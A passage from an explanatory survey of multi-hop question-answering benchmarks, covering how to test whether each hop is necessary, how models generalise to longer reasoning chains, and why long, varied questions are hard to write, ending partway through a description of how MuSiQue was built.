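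The last two rows are versions of MuSiQue and HotpotQA with false chains of evidence added to mislead the model. The false chains raise the BNR, but a model that answered correctly still does so after more than half of the deletions. A fall in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a question needs its hops, since FalseCoTQA is much harder than the other altered dataset but has a slightly lower BNR.

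### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that a model would need the evidence for every hop.

They first replaced the people, places and works in each question and its evidence with invented ones, so that a model could not recall the answer. In their example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and the answer becomes the Harbor Museum, which displays *Winter Letters*, a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. They also split some facts in two, so the text might say in one place that the manuscript is entry E7 in a catalogue, and in another that entry E7 is on display at the Harbor Museum.

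The other main change was to add competing paths. For each hop, the text gains at least one complete chain that resembles the true one but breaks the relation in the question. For example, Evan Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, which hangs in a different museum. A model that only looks for a museum now finds two and has to identify which writer is the son.

AI models wrote the new facts and placed them in the original passages. Automated checks and AI reviewers then screened for missing facts and accidental second answers. Human annotators accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. The researchers did not use the deletion results to choose which questions to keep, because doing so would have inflated the BNR.

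The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full text fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%, and around two thirds of the wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing path. The two BNRs cover different questions because the models got fewer right, but the gain is about the same on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions.

A smaller experiment with 73 questions separates the effects of the changes:

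| Version | Average accuracy | Average BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, plus both kinds of competing path | 82.8% | 91.3% |

New names and rewritten evidence more than doubled the BNR while barely reducing accuracy, which suggests that the models had been recalling many of the deleted facts. But 42% of deletions still did no harm, even though the models could not have recalled facts about invented people. Adding competing paths made most of these remaining deletions harmful. Entity-type matching is a likely explanation, since a model can answer a question about a museum without the deleted fact if the text mentions only one museum.

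The method also worked on other material. FRAMES is a set of questions that link to several Wikipedia articles but do not mark the hops, so the researchers had a model infer them. On 81 selected questions, the BNR rose from 7–8% to about 89%. They also wrote 216 new questions about very long documents from the LongBench v2 benchmark, and the BNR for these was above 96%. The gap between the best and worst of sixteen models was 13.9 percentage points on the original multiple-choice questions and 59.2 points on the new ones in the same format.

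### What BNR cannot tell

A model with a low BNR may still be making both hops. In the question about Andrew Wood's former band, a model that knows the history of rock can connect Wood with Malfunkshun even if someone deletes the sentences that link them. It still goes from the album to Wood and from Wood to the band, but the BNR counts the deleted hop as unnecessary. Trivedi and colleagues warn that their own test also penalises a model for using facts it already knows. Models can answer many HotpotQA questions with no text, so the 16.6% probably understates how often they combine two facts.

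Guessing also lowers the figure. The models were told to give only the answer and were not asked to report missing evidence. On yes-or-no questions, a model that had used both articles would still guess correctly after about half of the deletions.

Sometimes the text supports the answer through a second chain of evidence. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) points out that deleting a premise matters only when no other chain leads to the answer. Its reviewers examined correct HotpotQA answers for which a system had cited evidence other than the marked sentences. Depending on the system, between 14% and 28% of these answers rested on a valid alternative chain that the dataset's annotators had not recorded. In these cases the low BNR accurately describes the question, since the hop is optional.

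High BNR values also need care, because Tao and colleagues state that BNR measures whether a correct answer survives deleting a hop, not whether the model used that hop internally. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of HotpotQA, proposes a related test with the same caveat. It compares a model's score with both paragraphs against its best score with one or none.

BNR also does not measure whether the hops depend on one another. A comparison question could have a high BNR because deleting either article could prevent a correct answer, even though the reader can take the articles in any order. BNR can therefore confirm that a question needs two pieces of evidence, but not that its reasoning depth is two.

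### Consequences for accuracy-depth curves

The nominal depth of a question is the horizontal axis of an accuracy-depth curve, so an error there changes the curve's meaning. Suppose someone tests the steady model, which gets each necessary step right 90% of the time, on a benchmark in which only half of the hops are necessary:

| Nominal hops | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if every hop is needed | 81% | 66% | 53% | 43% |
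| Accuracy if half the hops are needed | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

Taking the lower row at face value gives the model a step accuracy of about 95% and a 50% horizon of about 13 steps, but the true horizon is between 6 and 7 steps.

Shortcuts can also exaggerate how steeply accuracy falls as the number of hops rises. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) reports that models generally score lower on questions with more hops, and that these questions are less contaminated by training data. If a model can recall the answers to many two-hop questions but few four-hop ones, its accuracy will drop from two hops to four even if it reasons equally well at both.

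Adding hops to a benchmark measures depth only if the model cannot answer without each added hop, and this needs checking separately at every depth. The 94.4% for the rebuilt MuSiQue is an average over 430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and 116 four-hop questions, so a weakness on the four-hop questions could easily go unnoticed.

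## What happens when systems trained on short questions meet longer ones?

Systems trained on short questions usually score much lower on longer ones. It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from reasoning, because longer questions often differ in other ways too, such as how many documents a system has to find.

### From two Wikipedia pages to three or more

*Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text* (Qi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduces BeerQA, a benchmark that combines one-paragraph questions from SQuAD, two-paragraph questions from HotpotQA, and 530 new questions that need at least three Wikipedia pages. The new questions appear only in the test set. One of them is how many counties there are on the island where the novel with the character Daisy Buchanan places its fictional town. The reader must go from Buchanan to *The Great Gatsby*, from the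 novel to Long Island, and from Long Island to its number of counties, which is four.

A system built to search exactly twice would have little chance with such questions. Qi and colleagues therefore built IRRR (Iterative Retriever, Reader, and Reranker), which has no fixed number of steps. It keeps a *reasoning path* that at first holds only the question, and then runs a loop:

1. The retriever picks words from the path and sends them to an ordinary search engine.
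2. The reader combines the path with each paragraph found and looks for an answer. It scores each answer by how much more likely it is than "no answer".
3. If any answer scores high enough, the system returns the best one and stops.
4. Otherwise the reranker adds the most promising paragraph to the path and the loop starts again, up to a set maximum.

One HotpotQA question asks how many copies were sold of the book whose character gave the toad *Ingerophrynus gollum* its name. The first search uses the toad's name and finds its article, which mentions *The Lord of the Rings* but does not give the sales figure. The second search uses that title and finds the figure of 150 million copies.

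IRRR's stopping rule works well on short questions. On HotpotQA, the system scored an F1 of 78.4 when it could choose when to stop, 77.8 when forced to take exactly two steps, and 19.0 with only one.

Qi and colleagues compared IRRR with GRR (Graph Recurrent Retriever), an earlier system that follows Wikipedia's hyperlinks. Neither system had trained on questions that need three or more pages.

| System | Training questions | F1 on HotpotQA | F1 on 3+ hops |
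|---|---|---|---|
| GRR | HotpotQA | 73.0 | 31.9 |
| IRRR | HotpotQA | 78.0 | 34.2 |
| IRRR | SQuAD and HotpotQA | 78.2 | 36.7 |

IRRR answers some questions that need more retrieval steps than it saw in training, so it has not simply learned to take two steps and stop, but it loses more than half its score on these longer questions. Qi and colleagues conclude from IRRR's lead over GRR that it "generalizes well" to them, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. When both systems were trained on HotpotQA alone, IRRR's lead shrank from 5.0 points on HotpotQA to 2.3 on the longer questions, so the lead is weak evidence that IRRR's loop handles longer questions better.

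The drop is also steeper than it would be if accuracy per step stayed constant. IRRR's exact match on HotpotQA is 65.7%, or about 81% per step over two steps. At that rate, three steps would give 53%, but the actual exact match is 32.5%.

The longer questions also differ from HotpotQA's in how they were written and which version of Wikipedia they use. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions in their own words, but Qi and colleagues wrote the longer ones from 50 to 100 templates, with roughly ten to twenty questions per template. They used the Wikipedia of August 2020, whereas the scores in the table come from searches of HotpotQA's 2017 paragraphs, which may lack some of the answers. When IRRR searched the 2020 Wikipedia for both sets of questions, it scored 69.9 on HotpotQA and 39.6 on the longer questions. The gap narrowed from about 41 points to 30, partly because some HotpotQA questions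 no longer had an answer in the newer text.

The 530 questions also do not all have a reasoning depth of three or more. About half are pure chains. Another quarter compare three or more entities that the question names, so a reader can look them up in any order, and the rest mix the two types. Since 495 of the questions need exactly three pages, the result also provides almost no evidence about questions that need four or more hops.

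### How much of the loss comes from search?

An extra hop gives a system another page to find, and it may fail to find that page before any reasoning begins. Researchers can separate retrieval failures from reasoning failures by supplying the right pages and checking whether accuracy recovers. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) did this in *HoVer* with about 26,000 claims derived from HotpotQA. The HoVer task is to find evidence for each claim in Wikipedia and label the claim as supported or not supported.

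Crowd workers first rewrote HotpotQA questions and answers as two-hop claims. They then lengthened some of the claims by replacing a name, which a search engine could have matched, with a description from another article. One claim was that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR racing series. In the three-hop version, "Patrick Carpentier" became "the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". In a four-hop version, "the Ford Fusion" became "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives".

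| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims for which a word-matching search finds every article in its top 100 results | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Labelling accuracy with all the evidence supplied | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| Labelling accuracy from the claim alone | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% |

Search results get much worse as claims get longer, but labelling accuracy hardly changes when the evidence is supplied. So in this dataset, extra hops are difficult mostly because the system has to find the articles.

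The flat scores in the second row make the models look slightly better at long claims than they are, because there are only two labels and a model can guess the right one more easily for longer claims without any evidence. Supplying the evidence adds 22 points at two hops but only about 15 at four. The search figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the search ran only once, on the words of the claim. It could not use a name from one article to look for the next, which IRRR can do.

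HoVer does not test whether systems trained on shorter claims can handle longer ones, because its training set includes 6,084 three-hop and 3,035 four-hop claims. Its results suggest that missing pages could explain much of IRRR's halved score, but the questions and search methods are too different to estimate the share.

### Answering longer questions at once

Researchers can remove the need for search by teaching a model every fact it will need. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 from scratch on profiles of invented people, with facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the test used questions held back from training.

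Each model was trained and tested on questions of the same length, so the experiment measures how much harder longer chains are to learn. It does not show whether a model trained on two-hop questions can answer three-hop questions.

In the larger of two datasets, every person had 20 relations to other people and the questions started from 100 different people, so there were 100 × 20ᵏ possible questions with *k* hops. Yao and colleagues increased the training set in stages until the model got at least 80% of the test questions right.

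| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The models generalised to four-hop questions, answering them almost perfectly after training on an eighth of them. With half as many four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3%. The number of training examples the models needed rose a hundredfold between two hops and four.

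The main cause was the number of possible combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, a model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. A model that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, needed only 100,000 four-hop questions plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little.

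Longer chains also need more *layers*, the stages through which a language model passes its input to produce each word. Yao and colleagues found that the model identifies the first bridge entity in the earliest layers and later ones in higher layers. When they varied the number of layers on the smaller dataset, the model needed three layers to answer more than 90% of two-hop questions correctly, four for three-hop questions and five for four-hop questions.

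They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers *L*:

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *p* is the number of bits in each stored number, *d* is the width of the model and *H* is the number of attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The proof assumes that the heads' attention does not depend on which person the question names, and the bound holds for the hardest sets of relations. The required number of layers grows with *k*, but very slowly. For the GPT-2 model in the main experiments, *d* is 768 and *H* is 12, so with 32-bit numbers the denominator is about 2.4 million, and the bound does not require a second layer until chains are millions of hops long. For chains of two to four hops, the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

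The models were small and the questions came from templates. The models still needed more data when the researchers used versions of GPT-2 with up to 770 million parameters, and also when they started from a pretrained model.

Like *ImplicitHop*, other studies have found that models can know two facts but fail to combine them without written reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models answer reliably when the second hop lies within the training distribution but fail when it does not, even if they know both facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts they had learned through further training, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

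### Why written reasoning makes it a different test

A model that answers immediately has to identify every bridge entity in one pass through its layers. If it reasons in text first, it can write down the first bridge entity and then run the longer text through all its layers again. Each hop then becomes something like a one-hop question, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain in the same way.

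Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested then-current models on chains of well-known facts. In one two-hop question, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The question templates have many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%.

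Among the models that had to answer at once, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, getting 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The prompts for these scores included an irrelevant count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the model more text to process before it answers. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions.

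When answering without written reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor Opus 4, which scored 31% at two hops and 7% at three. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, it got 96.8% of all the questions right and more than 95% at each of the three lengths. It also answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so without written reasoning it failed because it could not reliably combine facts it knew.

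Taken alone, the scores without written reasoning suggest that these models cannot handle four hops, while the scores with written reasoning show almost no effect of length. Each result is valid only for its own test, so the two kinds of score should not go on the same accuracy-depth curve, and a two-hop score of one kind cannot predict a longer chain's score of the other.

Models are also getting better at answering immediately. GPT-4, an older model, answered only 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly this way, and newer models may well have passed the four-hop limit. The limit also depends on whether the model has to recall the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, the model only had to match table entries. Opus 4.5 then immediately answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

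Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning still seriously inflated the Gemini scores at a bit under 10%.

### Training models to write out longer chains

Written reasoning removes one limit on the length of reasoning chains, but a model still has to learn to follow a chain to its end. Two common training methods are *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates worked examples, and *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for correct final answers. Several studies compare their effects on longer chains.

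Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. The target questions required combining facts from the training data with facts that appeared only in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might name the editor of a magazine, and the model would have to recall from its training data the occupation of the editor's business partner.

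Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of supervised training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on these combined questions. One used combined questions. The other used two separate sets, one that needed only remembered facts and one that needed only facts in the prompt. They call these two abilities "atomic" skills, but the questions in both sets already had two to five hops, so the model was not learning to chain facts from single facts alone.

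The hardest test used questions with at least one relation that had appeared in no training question:

| Supervised training before reinforcement learning | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 25.0% | 44.0% | 35.6% | 15.2% |
| The two skills separately | 59.8% | 49.3% | 47.9% | 30.4% |

Separate training doubled accuracy at five hops, from 12 correct answers to 24. The percentages and the total of 918 test questions imply that only 79 questions had five hops, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

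Cheng and colleagues included five-hop questions in training, so their test also does not measure depth extrapolation, although they use the word. About 50% of the training questions had two hops, 30% had three, 15% had four and 5% had five. Even that 5% could matter, because Ni and colleagues found that a few per cent of the data can make a large difference when models face new combinations of operations. The result is better evidence about unfamiliar relations than about unfamiliar lengths. Even the separately trained model lost half its accuracy between two hops and five.

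*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a stricter test of length. Models trained only on chains of three functions, each taking the previous one's output, were tested on chains of two to eight. With supervised training alone, accuracy on new combinations fell rapidly as chains got longer. With reinforcement learning added, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher on average.

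Models that knew the individual steps also needed to practise combining them during reinforcement learning. In the same study, practice on single functions raised accuracy on unfamiliar chains by 10 points, to 14.8%, while practice on whole chains raised it by 37.8 points, to 42.6%. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in models that had first learned two skills through separate supervised training. Reinforcement learning on each skill separately left accuracy on combined questions at about 28%, while reinforcement learning on combined questions brought it to between 51% and 73%, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were.

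Reinforcement learning on short chains can also improve larger pretrained models' accuracy on longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems, where a model needs the answer to the first problem to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy after this training, compared with 40.3% after training on unpaired problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But these chains were only one problem longer than the training pairs, and the models' pretraining data may have included longer chains.

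Chains of similar length can also differ in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on. But they learned to split a calculation into two balanced halves, as in (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), before they learned deep, lopsided ones such as 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)). Both examples have three operations, but the second has a reasoning depth of three instead of two because each operation has to wait for the one inside it. Some lopsided shapes stayed hard even compared with others of the same depth. If a test counts only operations, a change in the shape of its problems can therefore look like an effect of length.

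## Why is it hard to write varied questions with many hops?

Qi and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Greenblatt all built their longer questions from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names. HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote questions in their own words, but each question covered only two paragraphs. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split among tests of logical deduction. Datasets written by people have varied language but a limited range of arguments, while programs can generate arguments of any size but usually in repetitive language.

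*Linguistic diversity* is the variety of wording, relations and topics in a dataset's texts and questions. Each added hop makes it harder to achieve.

### Chains multiply faster than people can write

For *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers turned a few facts about an invented family into a short story. If the facts are that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's brother, a model reading the story has to work out that Ann is Cara's mother. The researchers counted the combinations of relations that lead to such a conclusion, which they call logical clauses, and the stories they collected for these clauses. The last column is the ratio of these two counts.

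| Facts in the story (*k*) | Combinations of relations | Stories collected | Stories per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,868 | 93 |
| 2 | 58 | 1,890 | 33 |
| 3 | 236 | 2,258 | 10 |

The workers wrote about a fifth more stories with three facts than with one, but the number of combinations was almost twelve times as large. Sinha and colleagues called it "infeasible" to collect many stories with more than three facts, partly because of this growth and partly because it was hard to maintain the quality of long stories. They made longer stories by joining short ones.

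The number of combinations roughly quadrupled between two facts and three. If it kept quadrupling, there would be about 15,000 combinations at six facts and 3.9 million at ten. Workers earned 50 cents per story, so ten stories per combination would cost about $75,000 at six facts and $19 million at ten. These are extrapolations from a single step, but family relations are an easy case because CLUTRR uses only 22 of them and many sequences of relations have no simple name. In the invented world of Yao and colleagues, each hop multiplied the number of possible questions by 20.

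### Finding something sensible to ask

HotpotQA's pilot studies showed that people can rarely think of a good question about arbitrary paragraphs. A two-hop question needs only one sensible connection between documents, but a chain through six documents needs five, and each has to lead to something a person might want to know.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) used a program to build chains by joining existing single-hop questions whenever the answer to one appeared in the next. Workers only had to write each chain as one natural question, and they earned 25 cents for two hops, 40 for three and 60 for four. The finished dataset has 16,899 two-hop questions, 5,910 three-hop questions and 2,005 four-hop questions, so each added hop left about a third as many. This drop was partly by choice, since the researchers limited the length of the questions and how often a question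 or bridge entity could recur.

The chains that a program finds can be odd. One four-hop question asks how many Germans live in a former colony that is on the same continent as Aruba and was ruled by the country that contains a place called Prazeres. The colony is Brazil, and anyone who wanted to know the number would ask about Brazil by name.

### Long questions need nested clauses

A question that hides its bridge entities has to describe each of them, and the descriptions go inside one another. The four-hop question below rewords one from MuSiQue, and the others are a shorter and a longer version of it:

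- **Two hops:** In which year did Napoleon occupy the city where Maria Theresa died?
- **Four hops:** In which year did Napoleon occupy the city where the mother of the queen who made the Louis XVI style fashionable at court died?
- **Six hops:** In which year did Napoleon occupy the city where the mother of the queen who made the style named after the king whose finance minister was Germaine de Staël's father fashionable at court died?

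The longest chain runs from de Staël's father, Jacques Necker, to Louis XVI, Marie Antoinette, Maria Theresa, Vienna and 1805. Each step is simple, but the question is almost unreadable because 22 words separate "mother" from its verb, "died". Linguists call this interruption of one clause by another *centre-embedding*. It goes no deeper than three levels in written European languages and hardly occurs in speech.

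Language models also struggle with centre-embedded sentences. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested models on 360 such sentences with one to six levels of embedding, asking questions such as who did what to whom. Models that answered without extended reasoning got about 80% right at one level and between 24% and 52% at six. No question required a second document, so if accuracy falls on long nested questions, some of the loss may come from grammar rather than the number of hops.

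The same researchers paired plausible sentences with implausible ones that had the same structure, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter. At one and two levels, the models did about equally well on both. By six levels, they scored over nine percentage points higher on the plausible sentences, which suggests that they were guessing from what usually happens. A model that loses track of a long question could also guess this way.

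Writers can make a nested question easier to read by moving the clauses to the end, as in "the city that saw the death of the mother of the queen who made fashionable the style named after the king whose finance minister was Germaine de Staël's father". But even then, *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, a study of English, Finnish, German and Swedish texts, reports that writers avoid going deeper than three levels in simple styles and five in complex ones. Each level is about seven times rarer than the one before, so four levels are about 340 times rarer than one.

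Phrases such as "the mother of" add a hop without adding a clause, so the number of levels grows more slowly than the number of hops. The rearranged question has six hops but only three relative clauses. A question with ten hops would still be far outside ordinary usage.

MuSiQue's workers could also split a question into two sentences. Giving every hop its own sentence avoids nesting, but it turns the question into a list of instructions, so the model no longer has to work out the order of the steps.

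### Each added hop can go wrong

Trivedi and colleagues warn that a small percentage of faulty single-hop questions can "compound into an intolerably large percentage" once a program joins them. The links between questions can also be faulty. Three automatic checks confirmed that both questions in a pair referred to the same person or thing, but workers still rejected about 8% of the pairs. If every link has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, the share of simple chains without a faulty link falls quickly:

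| Hops | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Chains with every link correct | 92% | 78% | 66% | 47% |

On an unchecked ten-hop test, a model that made no mistakes might therefore score only about 47%. Its score curve would look much like that of a model that consistently gets 92% of its steps right, so a researcher who saw only the scores could not tell whether the errors came from the questions or the model's reasoning.

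A chain may also have a second correct answer. MuSiQue's answer to the Napoleon question is 1805, but Napoleon occupied Vienna again in 1809. A reader can settle on 1805 only if the supplied text leaves out the second occupation. Every hop that allows two answers creates two branches, and the writer has to follow both to make sure they lead to the same final answer.

Shortcuts are even harder to keep out. Trivedi and colleagues removed the bridge entity's name from the second question of each pair and tested whether trained models could still find the answer and its paragraph. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter. If each of the three links in a four-hop chain had an independent 26.5% chance of passing, fewer than 2 in 100 chains built without the filter would have required a model to follow every link.

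### What programs can and cannot vary

A program can build chains of any length by following facts such as (Mumbai, country, India) in a knowledge base. Longer chains can combine relations such as "country" in new ways, but they can only use relations in the knowledge base's fixed list, called its *schema*.

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop, one of the two QAngaroo datasets. Each query is a fact with its last part missing, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), and a program follows links between Wikipedia articles to collect documents that lead to possible answers. The queries use 277 types of relation, and the researchers limited each chain to three documents.

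Narrow schemas produce regularities that a model can exploit. In the dataset Welbl and colleagues built, the answer was usually the United Kingdom when the article on London was among the documents. A rule based only on such pairings scored 74.6%. They had to cut the training set from 527,773 examples to 43,738 to bring that score down to 36.7%.

Welbl and colleagues still found errors when they checked 100 examples by hand. In 45, the answer followed, or probably followed, from several documents. Another 26 had more than one plausible answer, 9 needed only one document, and in the other 20 the documents did not support the answer or the sources disagreed. The program relied on the knowledge base containing every true fact, so it could not recognise a correct answer that the base left out.

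Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, used a similar process but had people reword the questions. Their dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, starts from simple questions with matching database queries. A program extended each query, for example by adding a condition or replacing a name with a description, then turned it into a rough question using 687 templates covering 462 relations. Workers then reworded each rough question for an average of 11 cents. One rough question asked what to do and see in Vienna where the number of building floors is 50, and a worker changed it to "What building in Vienna, Austria has 50 floors?"

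The workers improved the wording but could not change what the question was about. Talmor and Berant acknowledge that the mix of questions is "artificial from a semantic perspective". The later dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA has the same limit. According to *ConRAG* (2026), some of that dataset's 192,606 questions rely on 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather.

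### Measuring variety

Researchers measure linguistic diversity in several ways, and each measure leaves something out.

**Word overlap** compares texts that express the same facts. For two texts with word sets *A* and *B*, the Jaccard overlap is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both. "Anna visited her brother Tom" and "Tom had lunch with his sister Anna" share two words out of ten, so *J* is 0.2. CLUTRR's stories average 0.201 for single words and 0.0385 for pairs of neighbouring words, so workers did phrase the same facts differently. But the measure cannot show that every story is about a family. It also counts invented details such as lunch as variety, even if the relation itself always appears in the same words.

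Talmor and Berant counted the edits needed to turn the program's version of each question into the worker's version, and paid a bonus for larger changes. This gave workers a reason to alter words whether or not the question became more natural. The edit count also does not compare the finished questions with one another.

Counts of templates and words are easy to report, but a template count doesn't measure how different the templates are. "If *x*, then *y*" and "given *x*, *y* is true" count as two templates even though they mean the same thing. *FOLIO* (2022), a set of logic problems written by experts, reports a vocabulary of only 101 words for RuleTaker, a program-generated dataset of 500,000 examples. But vocabulary size depends on which text is counted. Sinha and colleagues report 3,797 different words for CLUTRR's collected stories, while Chen and colleagues report 1,396 for the dataset.

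**Readability** formulas estimate how many years of school a reader needs. Chen and colleagues use the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

They applied it to ProofWriter, whose puzzles are generated by a program, and LogiQA 2.0, which comes from the Chinese civil service exam, as well as to CLUTRR, FOLIO and their own dataset.

| Dataset | Source of the text | Grade | Different words | Size of argument |
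|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Program | 0.96 | 101 | No limit |
| CLUTRR | Workers' stories, joined by a program | 6.67 | 1,396 | No limit |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Exam questions | 17.10 | 10,004 | Not recorded |
| FOLIO | Experts | 18.75 | 4,351 | 1 to 7 |
| JustLogic | Real sentences placed in templates | 20.55 | 10,557 | No limit |

In the table, only JustLogic appears to escape the trade-off, with the highest grade and the largest vocabulary. It puts sentences from a collection of about a million into 50 patterns, producing statements such as "either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking". The grade measures difficulty, not variety. By the formula, the six-hop Napoleon question's 22 extra words would put it more than eight grades above the two-hop one, if the syllables per word stayed the same.

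None of these measures detects wording that gives away the answer. In JustLogic, a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. True and false statements repeat something from the paragraph, but uncertain ones do not. Chen and colleagues found that a rule using this and one other cue, without any reasoning, scored 79.6%, higher than the human average of 73.0%.

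An entry of "no limit" on size in the last column of the table does not guarantee long chains. JustLogic counts all the inferences in an argument, including ones that don't depend on one another. Only 2.1% of its examples with seven inferences form a seven-step chain.

### A law or a matter of cost?

The growth in combinations makes it very hard to cover every chain, but a test can use a sample. Sinha and colleagues tested models on 100 stories at each length. A researcher could test ten-step reasoning with 1,000 texts instead of 39 million. Each combination would then appear in only one wording, so the researcher could measure average accuracy but could not tell whether a particular failure came from the logic or the language. Training needs many more examples, so the growth in combinations matters more there.

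The pay for each question doesn't rise steeply either. MuSiQue's four-hop questions cost 2.4 times as much as its two-hop ones. Checking is a larger burden, because people make more mistakes on long chains. Crowd workers with limited time solved 40% to 50% of CLUTRR's stories with four or more facts, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved all of them, in an average of six minutes each. At that speed, one person could check 1,000 stories in 100 hours. Stories with ten facts would take longer, but the cost would still be modest for a research group.

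Language models have made questions cheap to write. Chen and colleagues consider the models too unreliable to write deduction problems because they ignore instructions, invent facts and make logical errors. Annotators did accept nearly all of a sample of MuSiQue questions that Tao and colleagues had rebuilt with AI models, but none had more than four hops. Even so, the main difficulty is now checking questions rather than writing them, and checking is limited mostly by money and time.

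The limit on nested clauses is close to fixed because it comes from how people use language. More money won't make a ten-hop question sound like something a person would ask. But the limit applies only when the question has to describe the chain. CLUTRR's questions give only two names, and the chain between them is in the story, where each fact can have its own sentence.

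## How deep do benchmarks in natural language go today?

Most benchmarks built from real text stop at four or five hops. To plot accuracy against depth, a researcher has to know each question's depth and vary it while keeping the wording, the topics and the difficulty of each step the same. None of the benchmarks below fully meets both conditions.

### How MuSiQue joins questions into chains

MuSiQue is the best-known attempt to ask questions about ordinary text that take more hops, and researchers still use it. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) says it is generally considered the hardest of three standard multi-hop tests.

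Because MuSiQue's chains consist of existing single-hop questions, Trivedi and colleagues could check each link before anyone wrote the final question.

They explain the need for checking by comparing *p*ᵏ, the chance of getting all *k* steps right, with *r*, the chance of getting the last step right without the earlier results. Unlike *p*ᵏ, *r* does not fall as *k* grows, so a dataset rewards a model for doing every step only if

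*r* < *p*ᵏ

This requirement gets harder to satisfy with every hop. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a four-hop chain about 66% of the time, so a last step that it can guess 40% of the time is acceptable. It completes a nine-hop chain only about 39% of the time, so from that length on, guessing the last step succeeds more often than reasoning through the whole chain. Extending the method to long chains therefore requires stricter filters than MuSiQue's.

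The construction has seven steps:

1. **Collect.** The researchers took single-hop questions, each with a paragraph and an answer, from five datasets based on Wikipedia. They dropped a question if none of five trained models got even part of the answer, because the question was then probably faulty.
2. **Link.** They paired two questions when the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other, and the two came from different paragraphs.
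3. **Filter.** They deleted the bridge entity from the second question and trained models to answer it anyway, from its own paragraph mixed with nine others. If the models came close to the answer, the pair went. They also dropped a pair if models could answer its first question with no paragraph at all.
4. **Assemble.** They joined the surviving pairs into structures of up to four questions. To keep the results readable, they used only single-hop questions of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words).
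5. **Split.** They divided the data so that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set also appeared in the test set.
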